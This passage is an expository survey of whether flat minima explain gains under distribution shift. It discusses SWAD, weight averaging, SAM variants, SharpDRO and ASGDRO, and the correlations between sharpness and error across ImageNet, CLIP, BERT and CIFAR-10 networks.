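Methods that look for flat minima often do better on shifted data than ordinary training does, sometimes by several percentage points. But they also change other things, such as which training examples count most and how long the network trains, so we have to check whether one of these changes could have produced a gain before crediting it to flatness.

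### The DomainBed test

Much of the evidence comes from DomainBed, a test of domain generalisation, which means training on several known data sources in order to do well on an unseen one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz created it to compare methods under the same conditions. It includes these five image data sets:

| Data set | Images | Classes | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 9,991 | 7 | 4 artistic styles |
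| VLCS | 10,729 | 5 | 4 photo collections |
| OfficeHome | 15,588 | 65 | 4 styles |
| TerraIncognita | 24,788 | 10 | 4 camera locations |
| DomainNet | 586,575 | 345 | 6 styles |

For each data set, the experimenters hold out one domain as the target and train on the others. They set aside 20% of the training domains' images to choose the settings and the stopping point, so the target influences neither. They then measure accuracy on the target and repeat the process until every domain has been the target, for a total of 22 across the five data sets. Every method starts from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The overall score is the average of the five data sets' accuracies.

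Researchers have struggled to beat ERM on this test with specialised methods. In the scores that Cha and colleagues collected, ERM averaged 63.3%, group DRO 60.7% and IRM 61.6%. CORAL, which trains a network to produce features with similar covariances in every domain, did slightly better than ERM, with 64.5%.

### Averaging weights along one run

SWAD, the method of Cha and colleagues, is a variant of stochastic weight averaging (SWA). SWA trains a network almost to the end, continues with a high or cyclical learning rate, saves the weights every few epochs and averages the saved copies. SWAD changes how often it takes a copy and when it starts and stops:

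1. Train with the ordinary ERM loss and monitor the loss on the validation images.
2. Start averaging at the first point where the validation loss is the lowest of three successive readings.
3. Include the weights from every training step in the average, not just a few copies.
4. Stop when six successive readings all exceed the loss at the starting point by 30% (20% on VLCS).

For example, if the readings are 0.50, 0.40, 0.42 and 0.45, averaging starts at 0.40 and ends once six readings in a row are above 0.52. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one.

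| Accuracy on unseen domains (%) | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, published scores | 85.5 | 77.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 |
| ERM, re-run | 84.2 | 77.3 | 67.6 | 47.8 | 44.0 | 64.2 |
| SAM | 85.8 | 79.4 | 69.6 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 64.5 |
| SWA, constant learning rate | 86.9 | 76.6 | 69.3 | 49.2 | 45.9 | 65.6 |
| SWAD | 88.1 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 |
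| SAM with SWAD | 87.1 | 78.5 | 69.9 | 45.3 | 46.5 | 65.5 |

Cha and colleagues report that SWAD gains 3.6 points over the published ERM scores. However, they trained three times as long as usual on DomainNet, and ERM also improved there with the extra time. Compared with their own ERM runs, SWAD gains 2.7 points, which is still large for DomainBed. SAM gains only 0.3 points, because improvements of up to 2.1 points on the other data sets barely outweigh a loss of 4.5 points on TerraIncognita.

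An ablation on PACS and VLCS tested SWAD's two changes to SWA separately and together. SWA with a constant learning rate averaged 81.6% accuracy on unseen domains. Averaging the weights from every step raised this to 81.7% alone, while choosing the start and end points from the validation loss raised it to 82.2% alone. The two changes together reached 83.0%. Choosing the start and end points therefore helped more than including every step, and part of that benefit comes from leaving out weights from after the network has begun to overfit.

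Cha and colleagues attribute SWAD's success to flatness. They measured the average rise in loss at random points a given distance from the trained weights, and SWAD found the flattest solution in every experiment on PACS. They also plotted the loss on planes through three sets of weights from the same run. ERM's weights lay near the edge of a broad valley, and the average of the three lay closer to its centre.

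But the centre of a valley isn't necessarily flatter than its edge. Suppose training bounces between w = −0.1 and w = 0.1 on the loss 50w². Both points have a loss of 0.5 and their average has a loss of 0, but the curvature is 100 at all three. In a quadratic valley, averaging improves the loss and leaves the Hessian unchanged. Real valleys aren't exactly quadratic, so averaging can also reduce curvature, and Cha and colleagues' measurements suggest it does. Some of the benefit may still come from being nearer the centre of the valley.

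### Averaging as a cheap ensemble

Ramé and colleagues offer a different explanation, that weight averaging may work because it imitates an ensemble. An ensemble is a group of networks whose predictions are averaged, and it usually makes fewer errors than its individual members. When several sets of weights are close together, averaging them gives nearly the same predictions as averaging the networks' outputs.

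Their analysis uses squared error and M networks produced by equally likely training runs. The expected error of the weight-averaged network on the target is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_T}\Big[\text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{var} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{cov}\Big] + O(\bar\Delta^2).$$

The bias is again the error of the average prediction over training runs. The variance measures how much a single run's prediction differs from that average, and the covariance measures how much two runs' predictions differ from it in the same direction. The last term, which the paper calls locality, depends on the distance between each run's weights and their mean. If the weights are too far apart, the model with the averaged weights no longer behaves like an ensemble.

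With a single network, the first three terms reduce to bias² + var. Averaging therefore replaces part of the variance with the covariance, which helps only if the networks disagree. The table gives invented numbers for M = 20 and ignores the locality term.

| | Bias² | Variance | Covariance | Error of one network | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.063 |
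| Inputs shift | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.149 |
| Label relation shifts | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.243 |

Separate runs disagree more when the inputs shift, so averaging their weights can remove more error. A change in the relation between label and input increases the bias, which averaging can't reduce. Ramé and colleagues confirmed that weight averaging fails on Colored MNIST when the relation between colour and label reverses at test time. They also cite a study which found that DomainBed's data sets mostly contain shifts in the inputs, so DomainBed is a favourable test for averaging.

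The earlier model with features x₁ = 2t and x₂ = t illustrates both the benefit and the locality condition. Suppose half of the training runs use only x₁, half use only x₂, and x₂ then becomes unreliable. The first group has a test loss of 0 and the second has a loss of 1, for a mean of 0.5. Averaging one prediction from each group gives the solution that uses both features equally, which has a loss of 0.25. If every run had used only x₂, the average would have a loss of 1, even though the shift is a covariate shift in the raw inputs.

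Averaging the weights of those two solutions doesn't work, because they are too far apart. In their balanced forms, with uᵢ = vᵢ, the averaged weights give coefficients of ⅛ and ¼, half of what is needed, and the model no longer fits even the training data. The prediction average is also the flattest solution by the rescaled trace, which is 1 for the average and 2 for either of its members. Even in this tiny model, we can't tell from the lower loss alone whether flatness or ensembling caused it.

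### Averaging separate runs

The covariance term suggests averaging networks that differ more from each other than those from successive steps of one run. In diverse weight averaging (DiWA), Ramé and colleagues fine-tune the same pretrained network in many separate runs, varying settings such as learning rate, dropout rate and data order, and average the final weights. The shared starting point keeps the networks close enough to average. When Ramé and colleagues drew the training settings from extreme ranges or initialized the networks' final layers differently, the averaged network could perform worse than the individual networks.

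They report DomainBed scores with the final layer initialized either randomly or by linear probing, which means training that layer alone before fine-tuning the whole network.

| Average DomainBed accuracy (%) | Random start | Linear-probe start |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.6 | 65.6 |
| Weight average along one run | 66.6 | 67.1 |
| Weight average of 20 runs | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Weight average of 60 runs | 67.1 | 68.0 |
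| Prediction average of 20 runs | 67.1 | 67.2 |

The main result of 68.0% is 4.7 points above the published ERM score but only 2.4 points above ERM with the same starting point. The 60 runs also used three different splits of the data, so together they trained on more of the images than any single run did. With a random start, averaging 20 separate runs was hardly better than averaging along one run, partly because a few bad runs on TerraIncognita and DomainNet lowered the average.

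The last row is the most informative about flatness. An ordinary ensemble doesn't change its members' ERM-trained weights, so it can't benefit from moving to a flatter minimum. Yet it gained 2.5 points over ERM with a random start, slightly more than the weight average of the same size.

Ramé and colleagues also checked that disagreement explains the gains. On OfficeHome, they trained networks on three styles and tested them on the fourth, "Art". For each pair of networks, they divided the number of test images that only one network got wrong by the number that both got wrong. Groups with a higher ratio gained more from averaging, and this effect was stronger in larger groups. Networks from separate runs had higher ratios than networks from the same run.

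### Flatter, but less accurate

If flatness explained the success of averaging, SAM should do just as well when its solutions are equally flat. Ramé and colleagues tested this on the same "Art" domain, measuring flatness by the trace of the Hessian. SAM's solutions were about as flat as those from averaging along one run, or flatter, on both the training domains and the target. But SAM's accuracy was 63.5%, compared with 65.0% for averaging and 62.9% for ERM.

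Cha and colleagues had found that SWAD reached flatter solutions than SAM. They measured flatness on PACS by randomly changing the weights, while the other result used the Hessian on OfficeHome, so the two don't directly contradict each other. But it's still unclear which method usually finds the flatter solution.

Combining SAM with averaging gives a clearer test. Ramé and colleagues found that the combination produced flatter solutions than either method alone, but lower accuracy on "Art" than averaging alone. When they averaged 20 separate runs instead, accuracy was 67.3% with ordinary training and 66.7% with SAM. The difference is small and comes from a single target domain, but adding SAM also reduced SWAD's score across the five data sets of Cha and colleagues, from 66.9% to 65.5%.

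Both groups suggest this happens because SAM makes the averaged networks more alike. Ramé and colleagues found that on "Art", two checkpoints from a SAM run disagreed much less than two from an ordinary run. Averaging SAM-trained networks therefore loses some of the benefit of an ensemble, and the extra flatness doesn't make up for it.

### Eight versions of SAM on four shifts

Schapiro and Zhao (2024) report a more favourable comparison for SAM in *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They trained small networks on one distribution and tested them on another without adaptation. Their baseline was Adam, a common optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately.

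Two of their shifts alter MNIST digits, one by rotating them 60° and the other by adding 1 to every pixel value, which originally lies between 0 and 1. The third uses Covertype, a dataset with 54 measurements for each location, from which the network predicts the type of forest there. The network trains on the locations nearest to water and is tested on those farthest away. The last uses portraits of American high-school seniors taken between 1905 and 2013. The network learns to classify gender from the earliest 2,000 portraits and is tested on the latest 2,000.

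| Accuracy on shifted data (%) | Rotated digits | Brightened digits | Covertype | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 25.3 | 85.0 | 69.8 | 86.4 |
| SAM | 26.1 | 93.9 | 72.3 | 87.8 |
| ASAM (adaptive sharpness) | 26.1 | 93.7 | 72.7 | 87.2 |
| FisherSAM | 27.2 | 96.5 | 73.1 | 88.7 |
| FriendlySAM | 26.8 | 95.6 | 73.6 | 90.8 |
| NoSAM | 24.8 | 95.3 | 72.5 | 87.7 |

FisherSAM scales the perturbation by an estimate of how sensitive the loss is to each weight. FriendlySAM removes the part of the perturbation that points along the average gradient of the whole data set, and NoSAM perturbs only the normalisation layers. The other three versions are mainly meant to reduce the computation SAM needs.

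Schapiro and Zhao report average relative gains of 4.76% for SAM and 8.01% for the strongest variants, or about 3.4 and 5.4 percentage points. The larger figure is based on choosing the best variant for each data set after seeing the results. Most of SAM's gain comes from the brightened digits. On the other three data sets its gain averages 1.6 points, and every method misclassified about three quarters of the rotated digits.

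Two differences in training could also each account for some of SAM's improvement. SAM used a learning rate of 0.01, while plain Adam used 0.001. Both trained for the same number of epochs, although SAM computes two gradients per step.

ASAM did no better than SAM overall, although adaptive sharpness avoids the rescaling problem. NoSAM came close to SAM or beat it on three of the four data sets, even though it perturbs only a small part of the network's weights. If these gains come from flatness, the measure of sharpness doesn't seem to matter much, and perturbing a small part of the network can be enough.

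Schapiro and Zhao then tried gradual adaptation, where the network trains on its own predictions for a series of unlabelled data sets that lie between source and target. The average gain fell to 0.82% for SAM and to 1.52% for the best variants. They also proved a bound on SAM's target error in this setting, but for large samples it is no better than the existing bound for ordinary training. They see this as another sign that the theory of flatness doesn't explain SAM's performance.

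### Balancing easy and hard features

Springer and colleagues found better features in networks trained with SAM and attribute these to SAM's update steps, not to flatness. Suppose an easy feature and a hard feature both predict the label. Ordinary training learns the easy one first, a tendency often called simplicity bias. The loss then becomes small, and so do the gradients the network needs to learn the hard one.

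To see what SAM changes, let the final layer give the features Φ_e (easy) and Φ_h (hard) the weights v_e and v_h, and let θ stand for the weights of the earlier layers. With labels y = ±1 and the logistic loss, the gradient for example i is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell_i = -y_i \underbrace{\sigma\big(-y_i(v_e\Phi_e + v_h\Phi_h)\big)}_{\text{influence of the example}} \underbrace{\big(v_e\nabla_\theta\Phi_e + v_h\nabla_\theta\Phi_h\big)}_{\text{learning speed of each feature}},$$

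where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^{−z}). SAM computes this gradient after a step that increases the loss. Such a step typically reduces v_e more than v_h, because the loss depends more on the feature that the network has already learned well. This makes the examples' influence more equal, and it makes the hard feature learn faster relative to the easy one.

A batch of two examples with positive labels shows both effects. The easy feature is 6 for the first example and 2 for the second, the hard feature is 1 for both, and v_e = v_h = 1. The scores are 7 and 3, so the second example has 52 times as much influence as the first. If SAM moves the final-layer weights a distance of 0.5, v_e falls to about 0.55 and v_h to about 0.78. The scores used for the gradient fall to 4.1 and 1.9, which reduces the second example's influence to 8 times that of the first. The ratio v_h/v_e rises from 1 to 1.4.

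Springer and colleagues tested the mechanism on artificial data with four inputs. A straight line separates the classes in two of the inputs (the easy feature), and the classes form interlocking spirals in the other two (the hard feature). Their network computes the two features separately, so they could measure how well it learned each one. They simplified SAM so that it perturbs only the final layer. Both SGD and this version of SAM classified the data perfectly, but only SAM learned the spirals well.

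They then tried to produce the same result without SAM by training with ordinary SGD and inserting a fixed ratio v_h/v_e into the gradient formula, first only in the influence of each example, then only in the learning speeds, and finally in both. Each change alone improved the hard feature by a similar amount, and the two changes together matched the simplified SAM at the same ratio. The altered training never computes a gradient at perturbed weights and has no sharpness penalty.

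This is good evidence that rebalancing is enough to improve learning of the hard feature, at least in this network. But Springer and colleagues compared the resulting networks by how well they had learned each feature, not by their sharpness. The altered training may also have led to a flatter solution, so the experiment doesn't rule out a role for flatness.

They could check only the first effect on real images, because the features in an ordinary network aren't separate and there is no simple way to measure how quickly the network learns each one. On CelebA and Waterbirds, SAM's perturbation did make the influence of the training examples more equal.

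They also measured feature quality on three of DomainBed's data sets by training each network on the source domains, then fitting a new final layer to labelled images from the target domain. SAM raised accuracy from 68.7% to 70.9% on OfficeHome's "Art" and from 89.3% to 90.8% on the sketches in PACS. The standard DomainBed test doesn't allow any training on the target, which may be why SAM gained so little in that test. SAM's features may contain more useful information, but a final layer fitted to the source domains won't necessarily use it.

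### Flatness depends on which examples count

The sharpness that SAM reduces is an average over the training data, so rare examples hardly affect it. If group g has share q_g of the data and Hessian H_g, the Hessian of the whole training loss is

$$H_q = \sum_g q_g H_g.$$

If a group makes up 0.3% of the data and its loss has a curvature of 100 in some direction, the group adds only 0.3 to the overall curvature in that direction. A solution can therefore be flat on average but very sharp for the people or images that a shift will make more common.

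Reweighting the groups can also change which solution is flattest. Add a third feature to the earlier model, so that f(x) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ with βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, and use half the squared error again. Suppose there are only two kinds of training example, both with label 1:

- common examples, x = (1, ½, 0)
- rare examples, x = (1, 0, 3)

One solution, β = (1, 0, 0), uses x₁ for both the common and the rare examples. Another, β = (0, 2, ⅓), uses x₂ for the common examples and x₃ for the rare ones. Both fit every example exactly. The trace of the Hessian for each solution in its flattest form is again 2Σ|βᵢ|E[xᵢ²].

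| Share of rare examples | Trace if the model uses x₁ | Trace if the model uses x₂ and x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 1 |
| 10% | 2 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 3.5 |
| 100% | 2 | 6 |

The flattest interpolator uses x₂ and x₃ when 10% of the examples are rare, and x₁ when more than 20% are. Group DRO can't distinguish between these two solutions because both have zero loss on both groups, but a method that minimizes sharpness on the worst group can. Which solution does better after a shift still depends on which features keep their relation to the label.

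### SharpDRO: flatness on the worst data

Huang and colleagues developed SharpDRO for training sets in which badly corrupted images are rare. At each step, the algorithm finds the group weights that make the current loss as large as possible, then applies SAM to the loss with those weights:

$$q^* = \arg\max_q \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta), \qquad \min_\theta \max_{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert\le\rho} \sum_g q^*_g L_g(\theta + \varepsilon).$$

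When the groups are unlabelled, SharpDRO perturbs the network's weights and measures how much its confidence in each image drops. Images with larger drops count more. In the experiments, more heavily corrupted images tended to have larger drops.

Huang and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet30, a 30-class subset of ImageNet. They added noise or compression damage to the images at severities from 0 (none) to 5. Severities 0 and 1 each made up 36.7% of the training images, and each higher severity was rarer than the one before, down to 0.3% at severity 5. They then tested each severity separately. Every severity occurs in training, so this covariate shift changes the proportions of the severities without introducing a new kind of damage.

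| CIFAR-10 with added noise, accuracy (%) | Severity 0 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 90.9 | 85.9 | 78.8 |
| SAM | 93.2 | 82.1 | 75.4 |
| Group DRO | 90.2 | 84.3 | 78.2 |
| SharpDRO | 92.9 | 88.4 | 84.7 |

SAM improved accuracy on clean images by 2.3 points but reduced it by 3.4 points on the most corrupted ones. Huang and colleagues suggest, as a likely explanation, that SAM mainly flattens the loss on common images. SharpDRO was almost as accurate as SAM on clean images and 5.9 points better than ERM at severity 5. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet30, it beat ERM by 3.6 and 3.4 points at the same severity. Without group labels, SharpDRO reached 84.3% at severity 5 on CIFAR-10, close to its accuracy with them.

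A larger perturbation radius ρ improved accuracy on severely corrupted images but lowered it on mildly corrupted ones. The best radius over which to seek flatness may therefore depend on the kind of test image.

The SharpDRO experiment is the strongest evidence here that flatness helps. Removing the sharpness term turns the method into group DRO and lowers performance by 6.5 points at severity 5. But group DRO is known to need strong regularisation, and the sharpness term also regularises. Showing that flatness itself is responsible for the gain would require comparing SharpDRO with group DRO plus an equally well-tuned penalty of another kind.

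### ASGDRO: a minimum that is flat for every group

Kim and colleagues proposed a similar method, ASGDRO, with a different motivation. A model that recognises waterbirds by their feet isn't relying on a spurious feature, but it fails when the feet are under water. They therefore want a network to use several reliable features at once, such as feet, beak and tail. The objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_g \max_{\lVert\varepsilon_g\rVert\le\rho} L_g(\theta + \varepsilon_g).$$

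SharpDRO picks the worst group before perturbing the weights, while ASGDRO picks it afterwards. If a perturbation raises group A's loss from 0.10 to 0.12 and group B's from 0.05 to 0.30, SharpDRO concentrates on A and ASGDRO on B. When a model interpolates the training data, so that every group's loss is zero, all groups tie under SharpDRO, but ASGDRO still picks the one with the sharpest loss.

For each group, the algorithm perturbs the model's weights, scaling the changes as adaptive sharpness does, and computes the group's loss at the perturbed weights. It then gives more weight to groups with a high loss, as group DRO does, and takes a step to reduce the weighted average loss. Computing a separate perturbation for each group takes a lot of computation, so in all but a toy experiment Kim and colleagues used a single perturbation computed from the average loss. They still evaluated each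 group's loss separately, but the shared perturbation may not be the one that most increases the loss of a rare group, which the objective is meant to protect.

The main theorem about ASGDRO is that it spreads a prediction evenly over the reliable features. The theorem covers a linear model with squared error and p uncorrelated features that all equal 1. If the model gives feature i the weight λᵢ and the weights sum to 1, a perturbation scaled to those weights can raise the loss by at most ρ²Σλᵢ². With three features, this bound is ρ² if the model uses only one and ρ²/3 if it uses all three equally. If one feature disappears, the model that used all three equally predicts ⅔ instead of 1, while a model that relied on that feature alone predicts 0.

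The scaling is essential because every exact fit of a linear model is equally flat under perturbations of a fixed size. The theorem also assumes that all the features are reliable. If one were spurious, the same preference for an even spread would make the prediction depend partly on it, unless differences between groups showed that it was spurious.

In the toy experiment, Kim and colleagues defined a loss surface for each of two groups, with one direction for each reliable feature. When the second group's loss was sharp in one of these directions, group DRO still converged, but ASGDRO had no optimal point there. When both groups' losses were flat in both directions, ASGDRO converged to their common minimum. Kim and colleagues also report robust results on a new benchmark for learning several reliable features and on existing tests of subpopulation and domain shift.

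### Can flatness take the credit?

If flatness protected networks specifically against distribution shift, methods that seek flat minima should help more on shifted data than on ordinary data. Cha and colleagues ran a version of the PACS experiment that also held back test images from the training domains.

| Accuracy on PACS (%) | Training domains | Unseen domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 96.6 | 85.3 |
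| SAM | 97.4 | 85.5 |
| CutMix | 97.6 | 83.8 |
| SWAD | 97.7 | 87.1 |

CutMix, which pastes pieces of one training image into another, improved accuracy on the training domains but reduced it on the unseen one, so a gain on ordinary data doesn't always carry over to a shift. SWAD improved accuracy on both, by 1.1 percentage points on the training domains and 1.8 on the unseen one. But it removed a smaller share of ERM's errors on the unseen domain (an eighth) than on the training domains (about a third). SAM gained 0.8 points on the training domains and an insignificant 0.2 on the unseen one, the opposite of what Cha and colleagues' conjecture about flat minima predicts.

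They also tested SWAD on ImageNet. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points on ordinary photographs and by 2.1 points on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the same objects. This result fits the conjecture better, but it fits the account of Ramé and colleagues equally well, because networks' predictions differ more on unfamiliar pictures and averaging can then remove more variance.

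On present evidence, flatness doesn't explain most of these gains. Ensembles match the benefits of weight averaging without moving any network to a flatter minimum, and making averaged networks flatter with SAM slightly reduces their accuracy. SAM's gains under shift are smaller and less consistent, and rebalancing the features can explain at least some of them. Flatness is most likely to cause gains when the method seeks it on the rare data that the shift will make common, as SharpDRO does.

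A decisive experiment would compare networks that use the same features and fit the training data equally well but differ in sharpness. None of these studies did that. Their main comparisons also used networks no larger than a ResNet-50, so the results may not hold for much larger pretrained models.

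## When have sharper models done better on shifted data?

The main evidence that sharper networks can do better on shifted data comes from Andriushchenko and colleagues. They tested whether sharper networks made more errors, using several hundred trained networks. Many of the networks were transformers, and some had been pretrained on very broad data. Sharpness had no general relation to error, but among versions of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, the sharper ones usually made fewer errors on shifted images. Differences in the learning rate may explain this.

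### Reading the correlations

Andriushchenko and colleagues computed Kendall's τ between sharpness and test error for each group of networks. A negative τ means sharper networks tend to make fewer errors. At τ = −0.5, for example, the sharper network has the lower error in 75% of pairs. If sharpness and error were unrelated, τ would usually fall between about −0.2 and 0.2 for a group of 50 to 70 networks.

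A negative τ on shifted data doesn't prove that the shift reversed the preference for flat minima, because the sharper networks may have been better on ordinary data too. Showing a reversal requires comparing τ on shifted data with τ on ordinary data.

The main measure is worst-case adaptive sharpness, the largest rise in training loss when each weight can change by up to a fraction ρ of its own size. For the ImageNet networks in the table, ρ is 0.002, so a weight of 0.5 can move by 0.001. The table gives τ with and without normalised output scores, because a network can look flatter just by being more confident. For results on several shifted data sets, the table gives the range of τ.

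| Networks | Normalised: ordinary data | Normalised: shifted data | Not normalised: ordinary data | Not normalised: shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 transformers trained on ImageNet | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.09 | −0.42 | −0.45 to −0.27 |
| 54 transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k | −0.48 | −0.51 to −0.33 | −0.10 | −0.07 to 0.11 |
| 72 CLIP models | 0.04 | −0.47 to −0.28 | 0.20 | −0.58 to −0.18 |
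| 50 BERT models | 0.04 | −0.21 to −0.09 | 0.04 | −0.24 to −0.07 |
| ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.18 | −0.36 | −0.42 |
| Transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | −0.20 | −0.23 | −0.68 | −0.63 |

Only the CLIP models show a clear difference between ordinary and shifted data under both versions of the measure.

### Transformers trained on ImageNet

The 56 networks in the first row are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. They differ in data augmentation, the penalty on large weights, the use of dropout and a similar technique, and the learning rate of a final round of training. Their error on ordinary ImageNet pictures ranges from 21.8% to 37.2%.

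The four shifted data sets were ImageNet-R (artistic renditions), ImageNet-Sketch (sketches), ImageNet-A (photographs that an earlier network misclassified) and ObjectNet (everyday objects in unusual positions and settings).

Worst-case sharpness was unrelated to error when scores were normalised. Without normalisation, sharper networks made fewer errors, but this held equally for ordinary and shifted photographs, so the shift did not reverse the relationship.

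Andriushchenko and colleagues got the opposite result for the same networks when they applied small random changes to the weights instead of the worst ones, and normalised the scores. τ was then 0.46 on ordinary pictures and between 0.31 and 0.42 on shifted ones, so flatter networks tended to do better on both. Without normalisation, the same average-case measure gave −0.55 on ordinary pictures and −0.60 to −0.40 on shifted ones, so sharper networks tended to do better.

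In transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of pictures, worst-case sharpness had a clear negative correlation with error when the scores were normalised and almost none when they were not. The reverse happened without the extra pretraining. Normalising the scores removes one known defect of adaptive sharpness, but it doesn't make the measure's relation to error consistent.

### Fine-tuned versions of CLIP

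The CLIP group consists of the base model and 71 versions that another team had fine-tuned on ImageNet. That team randomly chose each version's learning rate, number of epochs, weight penalty, augmentation and label smoothing (a technique that discourages extreme confidence).

Andriushchenko and colleagues found τ between −0.21 and 0.20 on ordinary ImageNet pictures for every measure and radius they tried. On the four shifted data sets, τ was negative in 44 of 48 combinations of measure, radius and data set. The strongest value was −0.67, on ImageNet-A with average-case sharpness, which means the sharper model had the lower error in more than four fifths of pairs of models. Three of the four exceptions came from the normalised average-case measure at its largest radius, where τ reached 0.26 on ImageNet-R.

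This is the clearest case where the preference between flat and sharp minima changes under a distribution shift. The correlation also held on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which contain photographs, so it doesn't depend on a change of artistic style. But the correlation alone doesn't establish whether sharpness made the models more robust.

### The learning rate as a confounder

The fine-tuning learning rate could affect both sharpness and error on shifted data. CLIP learned its features from a far larger data set than ImageNet, and those features are more robust to distribution shifts. Fine-tuning with a low learning rate changes them only slightly, but a high rate can replace some of them with features that work mainly on ImageNet photographs.

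A low learning rate also tends to leave a network sharper. For a single weight with loss ½hw², each step of gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature, so w converges to the minimum only if h is below 2/η. With η = 0.1, training can't settle where the curvature exceeds 20, but with η = 0.001 the limit is 2,000. This simple rule applies to plain curvature and not to adaptive sharpness, but Andriushchenko and colleagues found that adaptive sharpness was also higher in the CLIP models with lower learning rates.

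Sharpness and shifted error can therefore have a negative correlation even if neither affects the other. If the logarithm of the learning rate has a Pearson correlation of −0.8 with sharpness and 0.8 with shifted error, and nothing else links sharpness to shifted error, then the correlation between them is −0.64. If all three quantities are normally distributed, this corresponds to a τ of about −0.44, close to many of the values for CLIP.

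Andriushchenko and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and results from the other ImageNet networks give it some indirect support. The 56 transformers trained from scratch had no broader features to preserve, and their τ for worst-case sharpness was at most 0.15 lower on shifted data than on ordinary data, compared with up to 0.78 lower for the CLIP models. The transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k did have broader features, but they were fine-tuned at only two learning rates, 0.01 and 0.03, and their correlations didn't become much more negative under a shift either. This is what we would expect if the CLIP result depends on both broad pretraining and a wide range of fine-tuning rates, although the groups also differ in other ways.

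### Separating the two explanations

A first check that takes little compute would be to compare only pairs of the existing CLIP models with nearly the same learning rate and number of epochs. If the negative correlation disappeared within these pairs, those training settings would be the likely cause. If it remained, another setting related to sharpness, such as the amount of augmentation, might still explain it.

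A new fine-tuning experiment could vary sharpness and the learning rate separately. To vary sharpness alone, the experimenters would keep the learning rate, number of epochs and data order fixed and add a term to the loss that rewards or penalises adaptive sharpness. They would then select networks with the same error on ordinary ImageNet images, and check on images from outside ImageNet that the features had moved equally far from CLIP's. To vary the learning rate alone, they would adjust the added term at each learning rate so that every network ended up equally sharp.

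| Intervention | Shifted error if preserved features explain the result | Shifted error if sharpness explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Higher sharpness, features equally preserved | No change | Falls |
| Lower learning rate, equal sharpness | Falls | No change |

Both explanations could be partly right, in which case both interventions would lower the error. It may also be impossible to change sharpness much without changing the features, and then sharpness would have no separate effect to measure.

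### BERT with a constant learning rate

This confounder doesn't affect the BERT models because they differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. Andriushchenko and colleagues picked 50 models at random from 100 that another team had fine-tuned on MultiNLI. All had about the same accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI sentences.

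The shifted test was HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to make shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. "The lawyer was thanked by the judge" contains all the words of "the lawyer thanked the judge", but doesn't imply it. The models' accuracy on such pairs ranged from 5% to 55% in one part of HANS.

These differences correlated only weakly with worst-case sharpness, but more strongly with average-case sharpness. At one radius, without normalised scores, τ for average-case sharpness was −0.58 on the part of HANS that tests word overlap and −0.39 on the part that tests contiguous subsequences. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe the negative correlations for BERT as weak, but −0.58 exceeds in magnitude the threshold of 0.5 that they use elsewhere for a reasonably strong correlation.

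The learning rate can't explain this result. The result would fit the mechanism described earlier, in which the flattest solution relies on a spurious feature (here, shared words) and a sharper one also uses a more reliable feature, such as word order. But nobody measured which features these models used.

This correlation also calls for caution because it was the strongest of 36 with HANS and weakened to −0.16 when the radius doubled. On the third part of HANS, which tests whether a complete phrase within a sentence must be true, the same measure gave a correlation of 0.16. Sharper models also did slightly better on ordinary MultiNLI sentences, with a τ of −0.34. The experiment would be worth repeating with new seeds and a measure chosen in advance, because this is the only group in which the training settings were truly constant.

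### When groups of networks are pooled

Andriushchenko and colleagues considered three reasons why sharpness might have failed to predict error on ImageNet: the use of transformers, the size of the data set, and training that stopped well short of a minimum. To test these, they trained 200 ResNets and 200 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. They varied the learning rate, SAM's radius, augmentation and mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images. For shifted data, they used CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 test images with noise, blur and similar damage.

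Among ResNets trained with the same augmentation and mixup settings, flatter networks had clearly lower error on ordinary images. The pattern did not hold when Andriushchenko and colleagues pooled all the ResNets. An invented example with four networks shows how this can happen.

| Training | Sharpness | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Without augmentation | 1 | 8 |
| Without augmentation | 2 | 9 |
| With augmentation | 3 | 4 |
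| With augmentation | 4 | 5 |

Within each pair of networks trained the same way, the sharper one has the higher error, so τ is 1. But over all four networks τ is −0.33, because augmentation makes networks both sharper and more accurate. Pooling the pairs reverses the trend, an effect known as Simpson's paradox, which can occur without distribution shift.

Among the small transformers trained alike, however, flatter ones did consistently better only with heavy augmentation. Over the whole group, sharper transformers had lower error on both ordinary and corrupted images under nearly every measure of sharpness. So the larger data set and unfinished training can't be the only reasons sharpness predicted error poorly on ImageNet.

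In both architectures, networks trained with higher learning rates were flatter, especially among those with the same augmentation and mixup settings. Higher rates often help a ResNet trained from scratch but can damage CLIP's features during fine-tuning. If sharpness mainly reflects the learning rate, sharper networks will tend to have higher error when a ResNet is trained from scratch and lower error when CLIP is fine-tuned. Andriushchenko and colleagues consider this a general reason why the correlation changes sign. They also analyzed diagonal networks and found that the best sharpness measure depended on the data.

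### Regularised networks that are sharper and more robust

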